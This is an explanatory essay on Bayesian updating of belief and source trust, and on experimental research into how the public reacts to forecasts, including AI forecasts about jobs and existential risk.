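A person can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to update belief in an event and trust in a source together. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will do 40% of today's office work by 2035, and a 50% chance that a particular forecaster is reliable. The forecaster then announces that the event will happen. A reliable forecaster would announce this 90% of the time if the event is going to happen and 10% of the time if it is not. An unreliable one would announce it 80% of the time in either case, perhaps because bold forecasts attract attention.

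The table follows 1,000 imaginary cases, first with the official's 10% prior (her probability before the announcement) and then with a prior of 50%.

| Forecaster and outcome | Cases, 10% prior | Announcements | Cases, 50% prior | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, event happens | 50 | 45 | 250 | 225 |
| Reliable, no event | 450 | 45 | 250 | 25 |
| Unreliable, event happens | 50 | 40 | 250 | 200 |
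| Unreliable, no event | 450 | 360 | 250 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 | 1,000 | 650 |

With the 10% prior, the event happens in 85 of the 490 cases with an announcement, so the official's belief should rise to about 17%. The forecaster is reliable in 90 of the 490, so her trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 18%. An official with a 50% prior should end with a belief of about 65% (425 of 650) and trust of about 38% (250 of 650).

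The same calculation works for any prior h and any initial trust r. The overall chance of hearing the announcement is

N = r(0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)) + 0.8(1 − r)

and Bayes' rule then gives

belief afterwards = h(0.9r + 0.8(1 − r)) / N

trust afterwards = r(0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)) / N

Trust falls whenever a reliable forecaster would have been less likely than an unreliable one to make the announcement. Unreliable forecasters in this example announce the event so often that trust falls unless the official already thought the event more than 87.5% likely. If they announced it at random half the time, trust would rise for any event the official already thought more likely than not.

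Agreement from other forecasters can restore some of the official's trust in the first. If a second forecaster, whom she also gives even odds of being reliable, independently predicts the same event, her belief that it will happen rises from 17% to 28% and her trust in the first forecaster rises from 18% to 23%. A third such prediction raises these figures to 43% and 29%.

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months. Participants read that the historical chance was 5%, but their own average estimate was 29%. They rated the reliability of economists at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. After reading that an economist was "completely certain" of a crash, they thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less. When two more economists said the same, trust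 in the first one went back up.

The economist's tone of certainty probably doesn't explain the loss of trust by itself. Participants also read about a biologist who was completely certain that Norway's salmon population would grow, which they already thought 77% likely. Their rating of her reliability went from 0.73 to 0.75, and the small rise over three such reports was not significant. The experiment supports the direction of the changes predicted by Bayes' rule but not their size, because the researchers did not ask participants how often an unreliable expert would predict a crash.

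Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also found with everyday claims that people judged a speaker by how expected the claim was, and that their judgment of the claim depended on who made it. Some participants read that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read that drinking plenty of fluids is. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

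Strong prior views do not always stop people from responding to contrary advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people received a recommendation from an AI system whose workings they didn't know. People with extreme beliefs barely moved when the recommendation agreed with them and moved more when it contradicted them. People with intermediate beliefs moved less than those whose extreme beliefs were contradicted. In the worked example, the official at 10% moves by seven points and the one at 50% by fifteen. Under Bayes' rule, the official at 10% would move more than the one at 50% only if the source's announcement were more than nine times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't. The study's participants may have thought the AI system was that informative, or they may have overreacted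 to being contradicted.

### When rejecting a forecast is reasonable

An official who hears the announcement and still thinks the event unlikely may be reasoning well. Her belief should rise from 10% to only 17%, because an unreliable forecaster would probably have announced the event anyway. Averaged across reliable and unreliable forecasters, the chance of an announcement is 85% if the event is coming and 45% if it isn't. She should stay at 10% only if she was already sure that the forecaster was unreliable.

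She can also make the mistake of counting her surprise twice. Suppose the forecast surprises her, so she lowers her trust in the forecaster to 18%, and then she weighs the same forecast as though her trust had been 18% all along. Her belief then rises only to about 12%. The calculation that gave 17% already allowed for the possibility that the forecaster was unreliable, so the extra discount only keeps her belief closer to her original view.

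If the forecaster had instead announced that AI would not do 40% of office work by 2035, her belief should have fallen to about 3% and her trust in him should have risen to about 80%. Before she hears anything, there is a 49% chance of the alarming announcement and a 51% chance of the reassuring one. Weighted by those chances, her trust after the announcement averages 50%, the same as before it. If she expected to trust him less whatever he announced, her trust would already be below 50%.

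This also shows that someone can consistently doubt a forecaster's alarms and accept his reassurances, if there are grounds for thinking that unreliable forecasters lean towards alarm. Those grounds must not depend on disliking the forecast. An official who decided beforehand that unreliable forecasters predict dramatic events 80% of the time can justifiably use that figure. If she raises it to 95% after hearing a forecast she dislikes, she is protecting what she already believed. A forecaster's past record and financial interests are better evidence, because she can check both without knowing what he has just predicted.

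Some listeners go further and treat a forecast as evidence for its opposite. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for this by letting a source's reliability τ run from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the formula for belief after the source asserts that an event will happen:

belief afterwards = τh / (τh + (1 − τ)(1 − h))

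where τ stands for the listener's average estimate of reliability. If she puts it at 0.3, an assertion lowers a 10% belief to 4.5%.

Surprise alone can produce this reversal in the model. Suppose a listener gives an event a 10% chance and thinks every level of source reliability is equally likely, so that her average estimate of reliability is 0.5. When a source first asserts the event, her belief stays at 10%, but her estimate of the source's reliability falls to about 0.37. A second assertion from the same source then lowers her belief to about 6%. Campaigners who keep repeating an implausible-sounding warning could in principle make such a listener less likely to believe it. However, her reaction is hard to justify in most real cases. A forecaster who guesses at random on a yes-or-no question should be right about half the time, so it takes strong evidence to conclude that he is systematically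 wrong.

In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that two people can reason properly from the same forecasts and still end up further apart if they initially trust the sources differently. For example, two officials might both give an event a 50% chance before one forecaster says it will happen and another says it won't. The first official thinks there is a 90% chance that the first forecaster is reliable and a 10% chance that the second is, while her colleague thinks the reverse. If reliable forecasters are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones guess at random, the first official ends at 84% and her colleague at 16%. Neither has misread the forecasts, and more forecasts from the same two people are unlikely to bring the officials closer together. They would do better to compare their reasons for trusting one forecaster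 over the other.

### Why people think experts disagree

People's trust in a forecaster also depends on why they think other experts disagree. They may conclude that some experts are incompetent, that some are biased, or that the question is too hard for anyone to answer reliably.

In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 342 Americans about 56 forecasts in seven fields, including economics, climate change and terrorism. Each person rated seven forecasts, one from each field, on how often experts disagree about the topic, how competent and biased the experts are, how much they know, how willing they are to admit uncertainty, and how complex and random the topic is. The researchers averaged the ratings for each forecast and looked at which ratings best predicted how much disagreement people saw. They did not ask people to explain the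 disagreements.

They did this separately for people with higher and lower cognitive ability, and for people who said they knew more or less about the topic.

| Group | Best predictors of seeing more disagreement (regression coefficient) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cognitive ability | Complexity (0.21), bias (0.20), randomness (0.18) | 46% |
| Lower cognitive ability | Competence (−0.35) | 11% |
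| More self-reported knowledge | Bias (0.37) | 25% |
| Less self-reported knowledge | Competence (−0.41) | 20% |

The minus signs mean that people saw more disagreement where they thought the experts were less competent. Only the group with higher cognitive ability linked disagreement to the difficulty of the question, and they also suspected bias. People who thought they knew a topic well were no more tolerant of disagreement, but they suspected bias where people with less knowledge suspected incompetence.

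The cognitive ability score combined eight numeracy questions, which test the ability to work with numbers, and two tests in which people completed series of numbers or letters, so the results don't isolate numeracy. Cognitive ability was unrelated to self-reported knowledge, which suggests that people can feel well informed about a topic without having the skills associated with the "hard problem" explanation.

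The evidence is correlational, and in three of the four groups the best statistical model was only slightly better than the next. Earlier findings also conflict. Dieckmann and colleagues describe a Finnish interview study on food additives in which the *more* educated tended to explain expert disagreement by self-interest, and the less educated by the difficulty of getting scientific knowledge. In a 2003 American survey, 55% of respondents chose every explanation offered. It seems safe to say that many people suspect the experts before they blame the difficulty of the question, but it is harder to predict which people will.

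None of the 56 forecasts was about AI, but they looked between six months and 50 years ahead, a range similar to that of AI forecasts. The time horizon made no significant difference to the ratings, so people may make little allowance for how much harder it is to forecast distant events. If the pattern for knowledge holds for AI, people who follow the field closely will tend to attribute the differences in predicted dates to commercial or ideological motives. Polls on trust in AI companies measure this suspicion more directly.

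How much weight a forecast deserves depends on why forecasts conflict. An expert who guesses at random gives no information, whatever he predicts. A biased expert who still takes some account of the evidence is most informative when his forecast goes against his bias. By that logic, a company head who says AGI is further away than investors hope deserves more attention than one who says it is close. If forecasts conflict simply because the problem is hard, they all deserve somewhat less weight, but there is no reason to think worse of any forecaster.

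### Counting one source several times

In the worked example, trust recovered only because the second and third forecasters were independent, a condition people often overlook. If those two forecasters had just repeated the first announcement, the official should have stayed at 17%.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 people in each. In the first, some participants read four invented news articles that predicted further growth in Japan's economy and one that didn't. The four positive articles cited four different experts for some of these readers and the same expert for the others. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

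| Topic | Four articles, four sources: points above the one-article group | Four articles, one source: points above the one-article group |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | 15 | 13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after readers identified the sources | 14 | 11 |
| A bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

On both the economy and the tax policy, four reports drawing on one source persuaded people about as well as four drawing on separate sources. Readers had noticed the repetition, since they could pick out the cited experts from a list at well above chance. Their response could be reasonable if they supposed that four journalists chose the same expert because he was the best, but this is harder to argue for the tax policy, where the reports were student essays that all contained the same six facts.

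In another experiment, participants first said whether they would find agreement more believable if it came from separate sources or from a single source. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose a single source and 33% thought the two equally believable. Even among those who chose separate sources, four sources raised agreement by 20 points and one repeated source by 14, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 40 such people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect that they partly discounted the repeated source.

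People did discount repetition when the claim was about a bear on campus, which any student there could have seen. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when the truth is hard to know. AI timelines are harder to verify than the presence of a bear.

Madsen and colleagues found that people can take into account that experts are not independent when someone points it out. After the three economists had all predicted a crash, participants learned that the economists had attended the same school and used the same models, and trust in them fell again. In the sea-level experiment at Fordham, however, telling students that two forecasts came from one climate model made no apparent difference. The connection may have been harder to ignore in Madsen's experiment because participants also read whether the school had a good or bad reputation and re-rated each expert directly afterwards.

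This kind of dependence is common in AI forecasting. When many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a prediction, their readers saw the same group's scenario many times. Lifland and his co-authors called METR's November report the biggest influence on their new dates, so someone who treats the report and the dates as separate warnings counts some of the evidence twice. Journalists could prevent some of this double counting by saying which earlier estimate a new forecast relies on.

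### Narrow and wide ranges

A forecaster who widens her range is more likely to be right, but her audience may conclude that she knows less. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 923 people in total, reported in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*. Participants saw predictions by two teams of climate scientists, such as a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C from one team and 2.2 to 5.4°C from the other. Some participants chose which prediction conveyed more certainty or uncertainty, and others chose which was more likely or more certain to be correct.

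The wide range is the right answer to the question about correctness, because it contains the narrow range and is therefore correct whenever the narrow range is. Yet only about 40% of participants chose it, while 25% chose the narrow range. When asked which prediction conveyed more certainty, participants clearly favoured the narrow range. Across both kinds of question, in the experiments that offered three answers, 45% of responses treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% treated the wide range as more certain.

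Scientists who gave a narrow range also seemed slightly more credible. In one experiment, participants rated which of two teams seemed more trustworthy, knowledgeable and competent and had better models, on a scale from 1 (definitely the team with the wide range) to 5 (definitely the team with the narrow range). The average was 3.50 after questions about conveying certainty and 3.29 after questions about being correct, both slightly above the midpoint of 3. In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read an explanation of why people might associate wide ranges with either certainty or uncertainty, and still found the association with uncertainty slightly more natural.

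On these results, a single value should make a forecaster sound the most expert because it is the narrowest possible range, although it is also the least likely to be exactly right. This helps explain why forecasts like "AGI in 2027" spread so widely, and it gives each forecaster a reason to be more precise than the evidence allows. But the sea-level experiments found that when several forecasters publish conflicting single values, readers rate the whole set as less credible, so the field loses credibility when all forecasters do this.

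Stating the probability that a range will contain the outcome may reduce this problem. Løhre and colleagues cite an experiment in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow range with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving both a narrow and a wide range, though this complicates the message. Forecasters like Kokotajlo already do something close to this when they give both a median and an 80% range.

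### Words and numerical probabilities

Forecasters often describe probabilities in words, and readers interpret those words very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90% and publishes a table defining such terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues analysed how people in Britain and Australia understood eight sentences from an IPCC report. Although the participants had access to the table, their best estimates fell within the official range only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia. They took "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended.

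Ho and colleagues then drew up new definitions based on how Americans used the phrases. One of these defines "very likely" as 75 to 100%. Depending on the method, 44 to 50% of British readers' estimates and 41 to 45% of Australians' fell within the new ranges, which is an improvement but still leaves at least half outside. Official vocabularies also differ from one another. When Ho and colleagues compared them, the US National Intelligence Council defined "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, while Britain's Defence Intelligence defined it as 15 to 20%.

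Numbers convey probabilities much better than words do. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 North Americans an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast said that half of the civilians were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or to die), gave the probability as a range, such as 60 to 90%, or used both the word and the range. All participants first saw NATO's table of probability terms, which gives a numerical range for each term, but about a quarter saw a version without the numbers. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

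| Format, among participants who saw the full table | Best estimates within NATO's range |
|---|---|
| Words only | 40% |
| Words and numbers | 69% |
| Numbers only | 69% |

Adding words to the numbers brought no benefit. People who saw only words hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and their median estimates for both were close to 50%. Of those who saw only words, 23% answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only numbers. The wording may have contributed, because the forecast said that "half" of the civilians would survive or die, and the words-only version showed no other proportion. When Mandel and Irwin excluded answers around 50%, words still performed worse.

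Prominent AI forecasts often express probability in words instead of numbers. One official could take Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months to mean 5% and another could take it to mean 40%, and they might argue about policy without noticing that they had read it differently. Amodei's statement that very powerful AI would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030 leaves less room for interpretation, but still enough to affect a decision about insurance or defence. A numerical range would make the forecaster's meaning clear, though officials would still have to judge whether to believe the forecast.

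### Admitting uncertainty and revising a forecast

Forecasters who give a probability instead of a flat prediction admit that they may be wrong. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, by Burgeno and Joslyn, reports an experiment in which giving a probability helped preserve people's trust. As in the earlier snow experiment, participants decided whether to close schools. They saw an original and a revised forecast, based on historical records, and rated their trust. Half saw only the predicted snow depth, while the others also saw the probability that it would reach the six-inch threshold for closing.

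Inaccurate forecasts made both groups less trusting, but the effect was smaller among people who had seen probabilities. Those people also made economically better decisions. A reader who was told of a 40% chance of heavy snow has less reason to feel misled when it falls.

In this experiment, inconsistency between the original forecast and the revision increased trust, although forecasters often worry that changing a prediction makes them look unreliable. The increase was larger when the forecasts included probabilities. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the change alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more cautious. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) reports four snow experiments, and in all of them inconsistency harmed trust less than inaccuracy did. Burgeno's fourth experiment closely matches the design of her paper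 with Joslyn and probably uses the same data, so neither independently confirms the other. Several experiments support the broader finding that inaccuracy harms trust more than inconsistency does, but there is less evidence that inconsistency increases trust.

These results favour publishing a revision when the evidence changes, as the AI Futures Project does every few months. However, people know that a snow forecast usually becomes more accurate as the storm approaches. They can't assume the same of AI timelines, where a forecaster may move a date later one year and earlier the next without anyone learning which version was right. If AI forecasters attached probabilities to short-run predictions, people could at least check those.

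This result is in some tension with the experiments on wide ranges. A probability for a single threshold shows people how sure the forecaster is about the event that matters for their decision. They have to work that out from a wide range, which many take as a sign of ignorance. An official deciding whether to fund retraining by 2032 would probably find "a 30% chance by 2032" more useful than "between 2028 and 2060", even if both came from the same forecast.

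### Showing several teams' forecasts together

Governments that receive many forecasts can show all of them, combine them into a summary, or do both. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) compared these options using ten teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published during the pandemic. The summary, called an ensemble, was the median of the ten forecasts.

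In the first study, 309 Americans advised imaginary friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends wanted to keep the child at home if weekly cases went above 300 per 100,000 people. Participants saw a chart of the ten forecasts, a chart of the ensemble, or both, and gave a range that they were 95% sure would contain the number of cases.

| Charts shown first | Average upper limit (cases) | Average width of range (cases) | Advised sending the child to school |
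|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 578 | 414 | 37.5% |
| Ensemble only | 457 | 256 | 49.0% |
| Both | 480 | 305 | 55.4% |

People who saw only the ten forecasts expected a wider spread of outcomes and gave more cautious advice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outliers, since two teams forecast unusually high numbers and none forecast unusually low ones. The difference in spread was statistically significant in some tests but not others. Outliers also can't easily explain why people who saw both charts gave the least cautious advice, since they saw the same two high forecasts.

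Each group then saw the other group's chart. The average range narrowed to 296 cases among those who started with the ten forecasts and widened to 403 among those who started with the ensemble. Yang and colleagues describe the groups' final judgments as similar because the remaining differences were not significant, although the group that began with the wider average range now had the narrower one. Participants' advice hardly changed, and only 36.5% of those who first saw the ten forecasts recommended school at the end. The first chart may therefore have a lasting effect on a decision even when people later see the other one.

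The second study asked 316 people whether they would recommend flu vaccination, and varied the order of the ten forecasts on the chart. Participants' own ranges averaged 839 cases wide when the forecasts were sorted by the width of their ranges, compared with 712 when they were sorted by central estimate and 657 when the order was random. After participants also saw the ensemble, the order no longer made a significant difference. More than nine in ten people in every group recommended vaccination, so the charts could have had little effect on the advice.

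Yang and colleagues recommend showing the individual forecasts and the ensemble together by default, because many website visitors will never click through to a second chart. The case for doing this with AI forecasts is at least as strong, because a median such as the expert panel's 2050 hides how much the experts disagree, while a chart of individual forecasts draws attention to the most extreme date.

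It is harder to say which extreme would influence people most in a chart of AI timelines. The outliers in the COVID-19 charts all showed greater danger, whereas AI timelines would range from dates like 2027 to well beyond 2100. The chart would also need a separate bar for the probability of "never", because omitting it would make the early dates look more typical than they are.

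## Experiments in which the public reads AI forecasts

Researchers have also given members of the public texts about AI itself and measured the effects. Most of these experiments are about jobs, and a few are about human extinction. In nearly all of them, each participant read only one view of the future, although newspaper readers usually see several.

### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when experts give an earlier date. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year this "transformative AI" would arrive. The control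 group read no timeline.

Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including retraining, limits on automation, more funding for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a timeline, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but no more supportive of any of the policies. UC Merced's news item *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that readers thought automation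 might come somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount.

Zhang had found a similar split in three survey experiments reported in 2019. Information about automation convinced American workers that it threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, trade or immigration. A person can worry more about automation and still doubt that a basic income would work or that the government could pay for it. Menon and Zhang did not test beliefs about such trade-offs, so their results can't explain why worry and policy support did not change together.

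### Why the 2060 text stood out

When Menon and Zhang compared each group with the control separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about losing work within ten years. This is odd, because AI that arrives in 36 years should not put many people out of work in the next ten. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. That fits the Bayesian account, in which an implausible forecast reduces trust in the forecaster and changes beliefs little.

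However, Menon and Zhang did not measure credibility, and credibility could explain only part of the result. A reader who fully believed the 2060 text would have worried about 2060. To worry more about the next ten years, she would have had to accept the threat but ignore the date, or assume that job losses would build up long before transformative AI arrived. Either is possible, but the survey didn't test for them.

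The pattern could also have arisen by chance if the date made no difference. If each group had 610 people and all three texts raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), the effect of any one text would be statistically significant only about 41% of the time. In roughly a quarter of such studies, exactly one of the three texts would show a significant effect, and the 2060 text would be as likely to be that one as either of the others. The pooled comparison has 1,830 readers on one side, so it would detect the same effect about 57% of the time.

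The number of comparisons adds to the problem. Menon and Zhang asked about at least eight outcomes, and comparing three groups with the control on each outcome gives at least 24 comparisons. Even if no text had any effect, about one in 24 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. A significant result for one forecast and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that. With groups of 610, an increase of 0.13 standard deviations is significant and an increase of 0.08 is not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

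The simplest explanation is that all three texts made people think about threatened occupations, and that this mattered more than the year they gave. To test the credibility explanation, researchers would have to ask readers how believable they found each date and check whether those who found 2060 believable worried more.

### Reassuring evidence about jobs

The texts in Menon and Zhang's survey told people something many already feared. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) tested the opposite kind of message. Its survey, run in February and March 2019, covered 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected them to lower it. More than a quarter worried about losing their own job within five years.

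One randomly chosen group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. A second group read that technology affects workers differently depending on their education. Both texts cited the same published study of robots in 17 advanced economies, which found no significant fall in overall employment but a smaller share of work for low-skilled workers. A control group read neither text.

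The reassuring text lowered concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. If concern follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 44th percentile. The text about unequal effects made little difference, as Arntz and colleagues had predicted, because around 90% of respondents already expected unequal effects. The same reasoning may help explain Menon and Zhang's results, since a public already worried about automation learns less from a warning than from a reassurance.

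People drew different conclusions from the reassuring text depending on what they had thought beforehand:

| Earlier view of technology | Change in concern | Change in support for government action |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Less concern about overall unemployment | None |
| Neutral | More change in concerns about their own prospects and inequality than among pessimists | Somewhat higher |
| Optimistic | More change in concerns about their own prospects and inequality than among pessimists | Lower |

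The optimists and the neutral group moved in opposite directions on policy, so an average across everyone would hide much of the response. Although Menon and Zhang found no average effect on policy support, individual readers' policy views may therefore still have changed.

Trust in the source may have helped the reassuring text change readers' perceptions. About 90% of respondents who had read one of the two texts rated the information at the end of the survey, with 87% finding it trustworthy and 82% finding it helpful. The wording was cautious, and readers could see the full reference to the study. In a follow-up survey, Arntz and colleagues found no sign that perceptions had reverted.

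An AI forecaster can't offer the same kind of evidence, because the study of robots measured what had already happened. The survey also took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had direct experience of AI. It shows that evidence can reduce fears about automation, but we can infer little from it about how much a forecast would reduce them.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements

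Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing conflicting forecasts. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though they could earn money for a correct answer. Most (66%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

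Three groups of participants each read a statement by a different invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read political news.

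The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. They also offered participants a choice of three petitions to sign on Change.org, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
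|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The balanced statement's effects were fairly close to the average of the other two statements' effects, which is about +2 points for intervention and +4.6 for job losses. They were slightly nearer to the pessimistic statement's effects than that average is, though sampling error could explain the gap. People who read both a hopeful and a gloomy prospect seem to have given weight to each instead of ignoring both. But a single politician presented the two prospects as an honest summary of an uncertain future, so readers did not have to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

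Each statement also combined a prediction with a promise, so the experiment cannot show which of the two people responded to. Someone who reads a politician's pledge to protect workers may start to think that politicians should intervene, whether or not she believes the prediction.

As in the German and American survey, the statements mostly moved people away from their earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. Battiston and colleagues conclude that such messages reduce polarisation over AI, though they found the reverse in some groups, including people over 65 and workers in jobs highly exposed to AI.

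General demand for intervention did not produce matching support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. This resembles Menon and Zhang's pooled result for worry, where reading about the subject seemed to matter more than the forecast's content. The content did affect some measures. For example, people who had read the pessimistic statement were more favourable to taxing robots than those who had read the optimistic one.

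The fall in willingness to sign a petition came mainly from people without a settled opinion. Battiston and colleagues argue that this helps explain why politicians avoid the subject. Readers may also have felt less need to act once a politician had promised to, but this could explain at most part of the fall, because the pessimistic politician made a promise too and had no such effect. Nearly 43% of participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

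Two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The follow-up had only 2,991 participants, so it could have missed a small lasting effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as the pessimistic statement's original effect. Battiston and colleagues suggest that political messages wear off faster than factual information, which would fit the longer-lasting effect that Arntz and colleagues found. They also note that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government took place between the two surveys.

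A concrete demonstration may affect people more than a general forecast. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of language models doing the core task of the workers' own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

### Warnings of extinction

Some critics fear that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments whose plans they had published in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

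Participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones, and catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. In a University of Zurich article, Fabrizio Gilardi concludes that public discussion need not choose between immediate and existential harms.

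The experiments are good evidence against the claim that catastrophic headlines make people stop caring about present harms. They do not settle whether campaigns about extinction take up time in parliament or space in newspapers that would otherwise go to those harms. Survey respondents can rate both concerns highly without having to choose between them, as a parliamentary committee must when it sets its agenda.

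Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They think existential risk did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because it seems unconnected to their own lives. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they were looking for messages that prompt support, but a message that doesn't can still change what people believe.

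### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people's views changed after about an hour's exposure to arguments about AI risk, which gave them more chance to consider the arguments than a brief text would. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience.

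Nobody was on stage to argue that the risk is low, but Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and others. For example, he asked whether language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

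| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard none of the arguments before. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, too few to support a conclusion about experts. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. An attendee who found the talk full of new ideas might have decided that she had known only "a little" beforehand, which would by itself produce some of the pattern in the table.

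Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but it is equally consistent with people adopting the confident tone of a speaker they had just heard.

The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. A split of 29 to 6 would also be very unlikely if people had changed their answers at random. Something about the evening probably caused the rise, but without a control group it is hard to say what. The arguments may have persuaded people, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Answering the same question twice can also prompt people to reconsider. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 have no matching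 second one. If some of them left because the talk had failed to convince them, the true average change was smaller.

The organisers could have dealt with several of these problems by randomly assigning half the audience to answer before the talk and half to answer only afterwards. Comparing the halves would remove the effect of answering twice. To isolate the effect of the objections, they could have randomly assigned people to two sessions and left the objections out of one.

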